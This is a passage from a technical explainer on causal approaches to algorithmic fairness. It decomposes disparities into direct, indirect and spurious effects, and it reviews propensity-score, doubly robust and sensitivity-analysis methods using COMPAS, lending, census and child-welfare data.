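Under these assumptions, records identify the direct, indirect and spurious effects for a whole group, and the direct and indirect effects for people with particular values of Z. They do not identify effects for an individual, or for groups defined by their mediators or outcomes. Decomposing a gap therefore requires weaker assumptions than counterfactual fairness, which conditions on a person's full record.

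The drawback is that opposite effects can cancel in the average, as they did at the bank called South. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company prefers men by 20 points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. With equal numbers of each, the average direct effect is zero. Calculating the effect separately for each value of the confounder, age, reveals both preferences. If the preferences differed by education, which is a mediator, they could still cancel within each age group.

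### Assessing the COMPAS scores

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, turn the decomposition into a procedure for assessing a predictor.

1. Decide which of the direct, indirect and spurious effects business necessity covers.
2. For each effect that it does not cover, check that the effect of A on the prediction is zero.
3. For each effect that it covers, check that the effect of A on the prediction equals its effect on the actual outcome.

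The last step prevents a predictor from exaggerating a permitted difference. If no pathway counts as a business necessity, the procedure leads to demographic parity. If every pathway does, they argue, it leads to calibration, meaning equal outcome rates across groups at each prediction. The two criteria are incompatible whenever the groups' actual outcomes differ, except in degenerate cases. On this account, choosing between them means deciding which pathways are acceptable, and many intermediate choices are possible.

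Using data from Broward County, Florida, they applied the procedure to COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The outcome is reoffending within two years, the confounders are age and sex, and the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge. They imagined a court ruling that allowed the spurious effect of race but prohibited the direct and indirect effects. They then built a fair predictor by adjusting the data to remove those two effects.

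The table gives each effect in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals. Positive numbers mean higher rates for non-White defendants than for White ones.

| Effect | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Fair predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 ± 2.59 | 6 ± 2.96 | −0.72 ± 1.11 |
| Indirect | 5.06 ± 1.24 | 7.73 ± 1.53 | 0.25 ± 1.98 |
| Spurious | 3.17 ± 1.53 | 3.75 ± 1.58 | 2.75 ± 1.22 |

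The effects add up to a gap of about 8 points in actual reoffending and 17 points in Northpointe's predictions. Northpointe's predictions fail the test for both prohibited effects, while the fair predictor passes. Neither predictor's spurious effect differs significantly from the one for actual reoffending (p = 0.30 and 0.32). The fair predictor comes closer to demographic parity, but Northpointe's is better calibrated.

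Northpointe might have failed even if the court had also accepted the indirect effect. The predictions would then have had to match the 5 points found in recorded reoffending, but they show nearly 8. Recorded reoffending also depends partly on policing.

The direct effect needs more caution. Plečko and Bareinboim list race among the program's inputs and conclude that the predictions violate the rule against disparate treatment. ProPublica, the news organisation that published the data in 2016, reported that race is not one of the questions behind the score. If so, the program is not using race as an input, and the six points probably come from answers to the many other questions on the COMPAS questionnaire, which the analysis leaves out. A "direct" effect is the part of the disparity that remains after accounting for the listed mediators and confounders, so it may shrink when an analyst adds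 another mediator.

The test also treats an effect as absent when its estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small samples widen the intervals, so a predictor is more likely to pass when there is less evidence about it.

An analyst can divide the spurious effect further. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) compares the rate observed among White defendants with the rate expected if an intervention set everyone's race to White. The observed rate is 2.6 points lower (±0.4). Adjusting the White defendants to match the sex ratio of the whole population accounts for 0.4 points, and then matching its age distribution as well accounts for the other 2.2. Age therefore explains about 85 percent of the spurious effect for White defendants, which a court might find easier to accept than an unexplained association with race.

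### How the sorting of variables affects the answer

The same decomposition can uncover effects even when outcomes barely differ between groups. *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues, 2024) applied it to US census income records and to 466,566 home loan records from Washington State. The figures are in percentage points, and positive numbers favour the group named first.

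| Comparison | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000, White and non-White | 10.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Loan accepted, White and non-White | 4.1 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Loan accepted, non-Asian and Asian | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Lenders accepted Asian and non-Asian applicants at almost the same rate, so a test of demographic parity would have shown almost no disparity. According to the decomposition, however, a direct effect of 3 percentage points against Asian applicants was roughly offset by indirect and spurious effects in their favour.

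These figures depend on how the researchers classified the variables. The loan analysis included only the applicant's income and the size of the loan as mediators, so if race affects credit history and lenders consider credit history, that effect counts as direct. In the income analysis, Kohankhaki and colleagues treated marital status as a confounder. If race affects whether people marry, marital status is a mediator instead, and part of the 5.7-point spurious effect becomes indirect. A court that allowed spurious effects but prohibited indirect ones would then have to judge the same records differently.

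### Training predictors that block chosen pathways

When an assessment finds a prohibited effect, the institution needs a predictor without that effect. Path-specific fairness requires that A have no effect on the prediction along the pathways judged unfair, but allows any effect along the others.

Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser, in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018), impose this requirement while fitting the statistical model. Fitting usually means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable, but their method considers only parameters that keep the estimated effect along the unfair pathways within chosen limits around zero. The fitted model describes a fairer world that resembles the real one as closely as those limits allow.

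New applicants come from the real world, where some characteristics may be distributed differently than in the fairer world. For those characteristics, the method averages over their distribution in the fairer model instead of using the applicant's own values, so it loses information about the applicant.

Silvia Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019) keeps more of that information by correcting each person's record. A neural network infers the background variables behind the record, and a penalty during training reduces differences in their distribution between groups. The method then recalculates the variables on the unfair pathways as though A had a reference value, keeps the effects along fair pathways, and predicts from the corrected record.

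The admissions-test candidate scored 75 and would have scored 65 with A = 0. If the university considers A's effect on test scores unfair but its effect on department choice fair, the predictor receives a score of 65 and her actual choice of department.

Under the alternative equation for the score, which fits the same data, her corrected score would be 55. Nabi and Shpitser constrain an average effect, so they do not need to choose between the two equations, but the average can stay within their limits because opposite effects on different people cancel out.

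Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, use penalties instead. They train a neural network to minimise its prediction error plus λ times the squared difference between each effect and its target. The target is zero for a blocked pathway and the effect on the actual outcome for a permitted one. After each round of training, the algorithm tests the effects on separate data. It raises λ if any effect differs significantly from its target and lowers λ otherwise, until it finds approximately the smallest λ for which every effect passes the test.

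### What each pathway costs in accuracy

Plečko and Bareinboim train one predictor for every combination of blocked effects and compare their errors to measure how much blocking each effect increases the error. The increase from blocking the indirect effect, for example, can depend on whether the direct and spurious effects are already blocked. They therefore average each effect's increase over all six orders in which the three effects can be blocked.

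The COMPAS analysis used AUROC to measure accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random person who reoffends above a random person who does not. Blocking the indirect effect reduced AUROC by about 12 percent and narrowed the gap between groups by 5 percentage points. Blocking the spurious effect reduced AUROC by about 6 percent and narrowed the gap by 3 points. These are large losses, because guessing already achieves an AUROC of 0.5. Blocking the direct effect reduced AUROC by almost nothing. This agrees with the earlier finding that race has no detectable direct effect on actual reoffending, and it suggests that the six-point direct effect in Northpointe's predictions adds little to their accuracy.

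The results differ between data sets. In records of credit card defaults, with sex as the protected attribute, blocking the indirect effect reduced AUROC by about 5 percent and narrowed the gap between men and women by 1.5 points, while the direct and spurious effects were too small to matter. In US census data on salaries, blocking the indirect effect again reduced accuracy the most, but blocking the direct effect narrowed the gap the most for each unit of accuracy lost.

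Part of the cost of blocking the indirect effect comes from the way this method defines it. Suppose W = βA + ε, where β is not zero and ε has variance σ², and Y = αA + γW plus noise, with half the population in each group. A linear predictor with no direct effect cannot use A. If it also has no indirect effect, it cannot use W either, so it must predict the same value for everybody. Compared with the best predictor, its mean squared error rises by

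(α + βγ)²/4 + γ²σ²

The (α + βγ)² term is the error added by ignoring the total effect of A, and it matches Zhou and colleagues' formula for the error added by requiring counterfactual fairness. The σ² term is the error added by ignoring differences in W between members of the same group.

The predictor γ(W − βA) would use those differences, and changing A would not change its output. But A has a direct effect of −βγ on that output and an indirect effect of +βγ, so a rule that requires each effect to be zero prohibits this predictor. Such a rule can therefore reduce accuracy more than counterfactual fairness does. In the COMPAS data, it could prevent a predictor from using much of the information in prior offences that distinguishes defendants of the same race.

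### Who decides which pathways are acceptable

Data cannot determine which pathways are acceptable. Plečko and Bareinboim expect this to be decided through social consensus and the law, and they want engineers to work on it with social scientists, policymakers and legal experts. They call their own choice for COMPAS arbitrary. When they tried other choices, prohibiting both the indirect and spurious effects brought the predictions closest to demographic parity, and allowing both gave the best calibration and accuracy.

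Plečko and Bareinboim note that the European Court of Justice has, in some rulings, used the accuracy lost under a fairness constraint to justify a claim of business necessity. This gives courts a measurable quantity to consider, but it favours keeping the pathways that carry the most information, which may also carry most of the gap. In the credit card example, a hypothetical bank consults a regulatory adviser and decides that the indirect effect is acceptable because the mediators reflect how customers spend. The direct and spurious effects were already close to zero, so the bank keeps its original predictor and the gap does not change.

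## Propensity scores in measuring and reducing unfairness

To separate the direct effect of a protected attribute from the rest of a gap, an analyst compares people who differ in that attribute but are alike in every mediator and confounder. With more than a handful of variables, few people have such a counterpart in the other group. The propensity score reduces the variables to one number, so the analyst can compare people whose numbers are close:

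e(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x)

The propensity score is the probability that someone with characteristics x belongs to the group A = 1. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced it in 1983 for studies of treatments that were not assigned at random. In those studies, the score is the probability of receiving the treatment. They proved that, among people with the same score, the recorded characteristics have the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups. For example, everyone with a score of 0.3 has a 30 percent chance of treatment, so knowing their other recorded characteristics does not help predict which of them received it.

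Analysts usually estimate the score with a logistic regression and then use it in one of three ways:

- Matching compares each person with someone from the other group who has a similar score.
- Stratification sorts people into bands by score, compares the groups within each band and averages the differences.
- Inverse weighting counts each person 1/p times, where p is the estimated probability of being in the group they are actually in, so people who are unusual for their group count for more.

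All three methods implement the adjustment formula and need the same assumptions. Most fairness studies use group membership as the treatment. Others use a past decision, such as opening a child-welfare investigation, which leads to a different idea of fairness.

### A hiring example

Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, illustrate these methods with 24 invented job applicants. The employer hires 5 of the 12 women and 5 of the 12 men, so demographic parity holds. The propensity score is the probability that an applicant is a woman, given the type of job.

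| Job | Women hired | Men hired | Propensity score | Weight of each woman | Weight of each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible hours | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Fixed hours | 3 of 4 | 4 of 8 | 1/3 | 3 | 1.5 |

Stratification is the simplest method here because there are only two propensity scores. Women and men are hired at the same rate for flexible jobs, but women's rate is 25 percentage points higher for fixed-hours jobs. Half the applicants are in each stratum, so the average difference is 12.5 points in women's favour.

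Inverse weighting gives the same answer. The hired women count for 2 × 1.5 + 3 × 3 = 12 people out of a weighted total of 24, or 50 percent. The hired men count for 1 × 3 + 4 × 1.5 = 9 out of 24, or 37.5 percent. (The survey prints 25 points for one version of this estimate, but its formula gives 12.5.)

The difference estimated by matching depends on whether the analyst averages over the women or the men. If each woman is compared with the men who have the same score, the difference is zero for eight women and 25 points for four, an average of 8.3 points. If each man is compared with the women who have the same score, the average is 16.7 points, because more men than women applied for the jobs in which the employer preferred women.

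### Adjusting for effects of the protected attribute

The meaning of the 12.5 points depends on why women apply for flexible jobs. Makhlouf and colleagues suggest family reasons. If so, gender affects the type of job people apply for, which makes job type a mediator. Comparing people within each type then removes the indirect effect and leaves a direct effect. The total effect, assuming no confounders, is the raw gap of zero, because the employer's preference for women in fixed-hours jobs offsets women's tendency to apply for the jobs that are harder to get. The survey calls the 12.5 points the average treatment effect, a name that normally means the total effect.

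A propensity score for race that includes income or education removes indirect effects in the same way. This can be the right thing to do if the question is about one decision late in a series. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, consider prosecutors who read a police report and decide whether to charge the person arrested. The officer's perception of the person's race may have influenced both the arrest and the wording of the report. But the report already exists when the prosecutor reads it, so the prosecutor's perception of race cannot have affected it. An analyst can therefore adjust for the contents of the report and estimate

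E[Y(Black) − Y(White) | arrested]

where Y(Black) is the charging decision if the prosecutor perceives the person as Black. This corresponds to an experiment that changes only the race stated in the report.

The estimate requires that, among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, perceived race is unrelated to the decisions the prosecutor would make under either perception. Gaebler and colleagues point out that this would fail if prosecutors also saw witness statements that the analyst lacks and those statements were more common in cases with White suspects. Even a perfect estimate would leave out discrimination by the police. If officers arrest Black people on weaker evidence but prosecutors treat identical reports the same way regardless of race, the estimate is zero.

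### Overlap, extreme weights and trimming

Like the adjustment formula, propensity scores require overlap, meaning that people of each kind must occur in both groups. Very little overlap is also a problem. If 99 of every 100 applicants for a job are women, inverse weighting counts each man 100 times, so a single unusual man can change the result.

One remedy is trimming, which discards people with extreme scores. This makes the estimate more stable, but it then describes only the people who remain. In studies of discrimination, trimming first removes people in heavily segregated occupations, where unfair treatment may be worst.

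Another remedy is to leave out variables that nearly reveal the group. In *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016) estimated a propensity score for sex from US census records and dropped a variable for family relationship because it was a proxy for sex. Dropping such a variable improves overlap, but if the variable also affects the outcome, the comparison no longer accounts for it.

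Analysts can check whether weighting has made the groups similar in the recorded variables, but not in unrecorded ones. In data on US communities, Makhlouf and colleagues found that unemployment rates in the two racial categories differed by 0.68 standard deviations before weighting and 0.078 afterwards.

People with the same score can also be very different. For example, a part-time engineer and a full-time nurse could both have a score of 0.5. Such differences should balance out over many pairs, but someone investigating a particular complaint may find the comparison unconvincing. *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms* (2022) instead recommends coarsened exact matching, which groups numerical variables into ranges and compares only people who match on every characteristic. In its simulations, a measure based on this approach detected discrimination and sometimes outperformed existing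 measures. However, exact matching can leave many people without a counterpart.

### Why an average cannot clear an individual case

Qureshi and colleagues try to measure discrimination against individuals. For each person, they take the 15 most similar people in the data and compare the rates of bad outcomes among the women and the men. They give each man a weight of e/(1 − e), where e is the probability that a person with his characteristics is a woman, so that the men as a whole resemble the women.

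In their example, a woman with a low income has seven women and eight men as neighbours. Four of the women and three of the men have low incomes, so the shares differ by 4/7 − 3/8, or about 20 percentage points. Suppose the five better-paid men each have a score of 0.8 and the other three each have a score of 0.5. Each better-paid man then has a weight of 4 and each of the others a weight of 1. The weighted share of men with low incomes falls to 3/23, and the difference rises to about 44 percentage points.

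On the census data, the average difference was about 20 points against low-income women who were single, divorced, separated or widowed, or whose husbands were absent. For other married women it was about 1 point in their favour. These figures describe neighbourhoods of similar people, not the income any particular woman would have had as a man. Changing a few neighbours or their weights can also change the measure a great deal.

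No such average can establish counterfactual fairness. At the bank called South, changing the protected attribute would reverse every decision, yet matching shows no difference at any score if the recorded characteristics are unrelated to the background variable behind the decisions. Matching also holds the recorded characteristics fixed, whereas counterfactual fairness lets them change with the protected attribute.

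### Treating the past decision as the treatment

A risk score is often meant to guide a decision that changes the outcome. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, imagine a school that wants to identify pupils who will fail an exam without a tutor. In the past, tutoring clashed with girls' sports practice, so only boys received it, and everyone who had a tutor passed. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will appear unfair to boys on a standard fairness test, because many of the boys it identified had tutors and passed, so they count as false alarms.

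They propose judging the model by Y(0), the outcome a person would have had without the intervention. The counterfactual changes only the decision, D, and leaves the protected attribute at its actual value. The propensity score is now π(x) = P(D = 1 | X = x), the probability that someone with characteristics x received the intervention.

Coston and colleagues argue that changing the protected attribute would be harmful when predictions are used to allocate help. Suppose a girl is likely to fail because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. A prediction made as though she had been a boy might rate her as low risk and deny her the tutor she needs. This is a serious objection to using counterfactually fair predictions for this purpose, although it is weaker when the prediction decides who gets a job or a loan.

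Y(0) is unknown for everyone who received the intervention. An analyst could predict it from people who did not, or could weight those people to represent everyone. Doubly robust estimation combines the two. If m(x) is the predicted outcome without the intervention, the estimated average of Y(0) is the average over everyone of

m(x) + (1 − D)(Y − m(x)) / (1 − π(x))

The second term corrects the prediction using the people whose outcome without the intervention is known. For example, if 200 similar families are reported to a child-welfare hotline and investigators visit 150 of them, π is 0.75. The model predicts that 30 percent would be reported again without a visit, but the true figure is 50 percent, so 25 of the 50 unvisited families are reported again.

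| Families | Number | Value for each family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited | 150 | 0.3 | 45 |
| Not visited, reported again | 25 | 0.3 + 0.7/0.25 = 3.1 | 77.5 |
| Not visited, not reported again | 25 | 0.3 − 0.3/0.25 = −0.9 | −22.5 |

The total is 100, and 100/200 gives the correct 50 percent despite the bad prediction. If the prediction had been right and the propensity score wrong, the corrections would have averaged zero and the answer would still have been correct. The estimate fails if both are wrong, or if workers relied on something unrecorded that affects the outcome. The method estimates averages, not each family's risk, which could not be 3.1 or −0.9.

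### Results for child welfare and criminal justice

Coston and colleagues simulated two groups with the same risk, one of which had received a beneficial treatment more often. Their risk model was equally accurate for both groups when judged against Y(0), the outcome each person would have had without treatment. They then applied a standard correction that equalises error rates measured against recorded outcomes. Among people who would have had a bad outcome without treatment, the average predicted chance of a good outcome was 0.50 in both groups before the correction. Afterwards it was 0.58 in the group treated more often and 0.64 in the other. The correction therefore understated risk more in the group treated less often.

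They also studied more than 30,000 calls to a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose workers decide which families to investigate. They trained one model on all recorded outcomes and another to predict whether a family would be reported again within six months if nobody investigated. The second model seemed poorly calibrated by race when judged by recorded outcomes, because workers had investigated Black families more often and investigation had reduced their risk. The doubly robust estimates showed good calibration for both Black and White families.

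Nobody knows the true Y(0) for the investigated families, so the researchers looked for other evidence. When about half of all calls were marked as high-risk, the second model identified 73 percent of the cases in which a child was later placed outside the home, while the first missed nearly half of them. This supports the second model, although social workers make the placement decisions, which may reflect their biases.

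Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, use the same kind of estimate to correct an existing predictor. They aim for counterfactual equalised odds, which here means equal error rates across groups when Y(0) is the outcome. The method randomly changes some "high-risk" labels to "low-risk" and vice versa, with probabilities that depend only on the person's group and original label. It chooses the probabilities that give the fewest errors while keeping the differences in error rates between groups within a set limit.

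They tested it on COMPAS scores for 5,278 Black and White defendants in Florida, with a limit of five percentage points. The intervention was detention, which they defined as staying in jail for more than three days after arrest. A false alarm is a high-risk label for someone who would not have reoffended if released, and a miss is a low-risk label for someone who would have.

| | Before | After |
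|---|---|---|
| False alarms, Black defendants | 43% | 39% |
| False alarms, White defendants | 24% | 42% |
| Misses, Black defendants | 30% | 36% |
| Misses, White defendants | 53% | 41% |

The overall error rate rose from 36 to 39 percent. The gap in false alarm rates narrowed mostly because the rate for White defendants rose by 18 points, and very little because the rate for Black defendants fell. To raise the rate for White defendants, the method relabelled a random 23 percent of those who were low-risk as high-risk, a way of achieving equality that a court might well reject.

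Mishler and colleagues intend the COMPAS analysis only as an illustration. It adjusts for sex, age, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, but a judge deciding on bail may know much more. They consider the assumptions more plausible for the Allegheny County data, once they remove the roughly 20 percent of calls with a propensity score above 0.99. Removing these calls does little harm, because workers would investigate those families anyway, without needing a risk score. Keeping the calls in made little difference to the results.

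Another weakness of equal error rates is that a method can achieve them and still give the workers no information. This happened in the same data when the researchers counted a miss as more than twice as bad as a false alarm. Their method then labelled every family high-risk, which satisfies counterfactual equalised odds perfectly.

An institution might want both equal treatment and equal results. In counterfactual terms, a person would have the same chance of the intervention, and the same expected outcome, whatever their protected attribute. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) states that such a policy either does not exist or is unique. Suppose a pupil would score ten points higher as a girl than as a boy without a tutor, but ten points higher as a boy than as a girl with one. Giving the pupil a 50 percent chance of a tutor in both cases makes the expected scores equal. If the pupil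 would score higher as a girl both with and without a tutor, giving the same chance of a tutor in both cases cannot make the expected scores equal.

### FairMatch and parity by construction

In *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) use matching to test predictors for unfairness and reduce it. They argue that a random test set inherits the imbalances of the training data, so fairness should also be measured on comparable people. Their method, FairMatch, pairs people in the test set who have similar propensity scores but different protected attributes. It assumes that the model treats these pairs fairly and adjusts decision thresholds only for everyone else.

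The evaluation of FairMatch used six data sets: census incomes (Adult), COMPAS, German credit, bank marketing, heart disease and medical care. In the Adult data, FairMatch matched men with women for 19 percent of the test set. The gap between men and women in the rate of favourable predictions was 19 percentage points in the full test set and zero among the matched people.

The pseudocode casts doubt on what that zero means, because it fits the "propensity model" to the outcome label, which for Adult is whether a person earns over $50,000. A propensity score for sex would have to be fitted to sex. The score in the pseudocode is a predicted chance of a high income, so matching on it pairs men and women whose predictions are already similar.

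Suppose men and women are matched on the score from the model under test, which makes a favourable prediction when the score is above 0.5. A man and a woman who both score 0.4 receive the same unfavourable prediction. Unless a pair's scores fall on either side of the threshold, both people receive the same prediction, so the matched men and women have equal rates of favourable predictions. The rates would be equal even if the model wrongly subtracted 0.2 from every woman's score, because a woman who should have scored 0.6 would be matched with a man who scored 0.4.

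The published results fit this explanation. The gap in favourable predictions fell to zero for every data set and protected attribute. Results were less uniform on measures that also depend on people's actual outcomes, and the average gap in true and false positive rates rose sevenfold on the small heart-disease data set. The explanation remains somewhat uncertain because the pseudocode calculates distances between people's features, while the text describes matching on scores. Matching closely on features would also tend to produce similar predictions, but it would not guarantee a gap of exactly zero.

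Matching men and women on a real propensity score for sex would give a more useful test. The matched groups would have similar distributions of the other recorded characteristics, so a model that did not use sex would give them similar predictions on average. A remaining gap would suggest that the model used sex directly. The test would still not detect unfair use of a proxy included in the score, since matching balances the proxy too.

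For the unmatched people, FairMatch shifts each group's threshold until the difference between the groups' average scores is no longer statistically significant, while keeping the shifts small. The table shows the results for logistic regression, which appear to cover the whole test set. The comparison method, exponentiated gradient reduction, trains the predictor under a fairness constraint. Each cell gives the gap in favourable predictions in percentage points, then the accuracy in percent.

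| Data and attribute | Original | FairMatch | Exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 19 / 84 | 14 / 84 | 12 / 84 |
| Adult, race | 11 / 85 | 7 / 85 | 7 / 84 |
| COMPAS, sex | 33 / 66 | 14 / 65 | 4 / 65 |
| COMPAS, race | 20 / 66 | 3 / 65 | 8 / 66 |
| Bank marketing, age | 11 / 90 | 11 / 85 | 5 / 90 |
| German credit, sex | 12 / 77 | 4 / 75 | 5 / 75 |
| Heart disease, age | 41 / 83 | 24 / 82 | 24 / 83 |
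| Medical care, race | 14 / 87 | 4 / 88 | 5 / 86 |

FairMatch narrows the gap in seven of the eight comparisons, usually with little loss of accuracy. Peng and colleagues conclude that it performs as well as or better than existing methods in most cases. On this measure it beats exponentiated gradient reduction three times, ties twice and loses three times. Its worst result is on the bank data, where accuracy falls by five points and the gap does not change. With gradient-boosted trees instead of logistic regression, it narrows that gap from 11 points to 8 and accuracy stays at 91 percent.

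## Fairness estimates when the causal assumptions are uncertain

Matching and weighting cannot balance characteristics that nobody recorded, and hidden characteristics are only one source of error. Causal estimates of fairness can go wrong in four ways:

- The graph is wrong. An analyst who reverses the arrow from salary to cars, for example, will treat a person's car as unaffected by race.
- Two variables have an unmeasured common cause, and the analyst mistakes the resulting association for an effect.
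- The data leave people out in a way that depends on the protected attribute. Law-school records contain nobody who was discouraged from applying.
- The graph is right and the data are complete, but several models fit both and give different answers to a counterfactual question.

Collecting more of the same data solves none of these problems. Several researchers therefore report a range of estimates, or look for predictors that stay roughly fair across the range.

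### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose a court rates 60 percent of people with A = 1 and 40 percent of people with A = 0 as high-risk, and there are no confounders. Of the people with A = 1 whom it rated high-risk, what fraction would have avoided that rating if A had been 0?

Suppose two models share a background variable U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. In both, a person with A = 1 is high-risk if U is below 0.6. With A = 0, the same person is high-risk if U is below 0.4 in the first model, and if U is above 0.6 in the second. Both models reproduce the court's rates. But if A had been 0, a third of the high-risk people with A = 1 would have avoided the rating in the first model, and all of them would have in the second.

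The share cannot be below a third under any model, because only 40 percent of the group would have been high-risk with A = 0. It therefore lies between a third and one. This is called partial identification, which means that the data and assumptions give bounds on a quantity but not a single value. The bounds can also be narrow. For example, if the court's rates were 90 and 70 percent, the share would lie between 22 and 33 percent. An extra assumption can reduce the bounds to a single value. If having A = 1 never lowers anyone's rating, the share in the original example is exactly a third.

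### How much hidden confounding would overturn a finding

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes some hidden confounding, recalculates the result, and increases the amount of confounding until the finding no longer holds. Experts then judge whether that much confounding is plausible. The approach goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies sensitivity analysis to predictors that use residuals, such as Fair Add. The sensitivity parameter, p, is the correlation between the error terms of two variables. In the law-school data, the variables are grades before law school (GPA) and the entrance exam score (LSAT).

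1. Fit a causal model with p = 0 and train a predictor on its residuals.
2. Fit a second model with p fixed at another value, such as 0.5.
3. Use the second model to calculate the GPA and LSAT score each student would have had with a different race.
4. Convert these scores into residuals using the first model, and apply the predictor to them.
5. Average the squared difference between the students' actual and counterfactual predictions.

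When there are more than two variables, the algorithm searches for the correlations that cause the most unfairness, subject to a limit on their size. Kilbertus and colleagues applied it to a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, predicting health from satisfaction with the job, managers and organisation.

In both data sets, unfairness rose quickly at small correlations, changed little over a wide range and rose again near 1. The researchers suspect that a slightly misspecified model caused the early rise and numerical instability the late one. A linear example supports their suspicion that the cause was something other than confounding. Suppose GPA = aA + ε<sub>G</sub> and LSAT = bA + c·GPA + ε<sub>L</sub>. If the errors are correlated, a regression of LSAT on A and GPA overstates c by k and understates b by ka. When A rises by one, GPA rises by a, so the two mistakes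 cancel, the residual does not change and the predictor stays fair at every value of p. The measured unfairness must therefore come from the curved relationships that the researchers allowed, or from the fitting.

The fair predictor also scored better than ordinary predictors at every correlation tested, but the comparison is uneven because the two kinds of predictor were scored differently. The fair predictor's score measured how much its output changed with race, while the ordinary predictors' scores measured how far their output differed from the fair predictor's. An ordinary predictor can therefore score badly simply because it uses more information.

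Kilbertus and colleagues consider hidden causes shared by the other variables, but not ones connected to the protected attribute. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows hidden confounding between the attribute and the outcome, the mediators or the recorded confounders. A parameter Γ limits the strength of this confounding. If Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ = 2, learning a person's hidden characteristic could at most double or halve the odds that she belongs to a group, given her recorded confounders.

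For example, suppose half of all defendants belong to group a, and half of that group have a long criminal record. With Γ = 2, between 25 and 75 percent of the other defendants would have had a long record as members of group a. If everyone belonged to group a, between 37.5 and 62.5 percent of all defendants would therefore have a long record. Schröder and colleagues combine ranges like this into bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The bounds contain the true effects only if Γ is large enough, which we cannot confirm from the data.

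They also train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst case for each effect within a chosen limit. The table gives bounds averaged over five runs on simulated data with hidden confounding.

| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Constrained, assuming no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
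| Constrained in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The worst-case predictor does best, but its advantage over the second predictor is uncertain because the second predictor's direct effect varied by about 0.05 between runs. On a US survey of prison inmates, an ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-White drug offenders than for White ones, while the worst-case predictor predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in that survey, and a predictor that only enforced demographic parity would have produced the same pattern.

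Sensitivity analysis also works for group measures. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) considers selection bias, faulty outcome labels and outside policies that alter outcomes. Demographic parity was the most robust measure, and the most fragile was predictive parity, which compares outcomes among people with the same prediction. This is partly because demographic parity ignores outcomes, so mistakes in recording them cannot affect it. That makes demographic parity easier to measure, but it doesn't make it a more appropriate definition of fairness.

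### Selection into the data

Most causal models of fairness assume that nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute and that the background variables are independent. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that these assumptions together imply ignorability, which random assignment guarantees in a trial:

X(a) is independent of A, for every value a

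Here X(a) is the record a person would have with A = a. Among law-school applicants, this means that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have had the same range of grades and scores as the women who applied. But some of those men might never have applied if they had been born female. In the 1950s, many would not have gone to college, so they would have had no GPA.

Assuming ignorability can also produce unfair predictions. A student who qualifies to apply despite a disability that halves her study time would probably have outperformed most applicants if she did not have the disability. A model that assumes ignorability treats such students, on average, as ordinary applicants.

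Fawkes and colleagues derive a test that can sometimes rule the assumption out. They apply it to the census income data, which include only people who worked and earned more than $100. They calculate that a woman in the general population is 0.475 times as likely as a man to be in the data. Under the usual assumptions, women with any given record would have been 1/0.475, or 2.1, times as likely to be included had they been men. This is impossible for women who meet the entry rules, because their probability of being included is already 1. No model of the usual kind can therefore give the right counterfactuals for these data. Chiappa used the same data in experiments on path-specific fairness, as did Nabi and Shpitser.

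When ignorability fails, a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to the fitted model is guaranteed to satisfy only demographic parity among the people selected. Fawkes and colleagues would accept ignorability for sex in a census or a random sample of the population, but in other data it would hold only if the effects of selection balanced out exactly. They doubt that it holds for race even in a census, because race is associated from birth with a family's education, wealth and neighbourhood.

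### Fairness under several models at once

An analyst who cannot choose between causal models might require a predictor to be fair under all of them, but this can leave very little information to predict with. Under the two equations for the admissions test, a candidate with A = 1 who scored 75 would have scored either 65 or 55 with A = 0. A predictor that is fair under both must treat five points above a group's average the same as five points below it, so the university could use how far a candidate's score is from the group's average but not whether it is above or below. Adding more models can force the predictor to give every candidate the same prediction.

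Russell, Kusner and colleagues, in *When Worlds Collide* (2017), therefore allow the prediction to change by up to ε. When a model gives a range of counterfactual records, the change must stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For each model and each person, training adds a penalty of

max(0, |f(x, a) − f(x′, a′)| − ε)

where x′ is the person's counterfactual record under that model. The algorithm multiplies the penalties by λ and looks for the smallest λ that satisfies the requirement.

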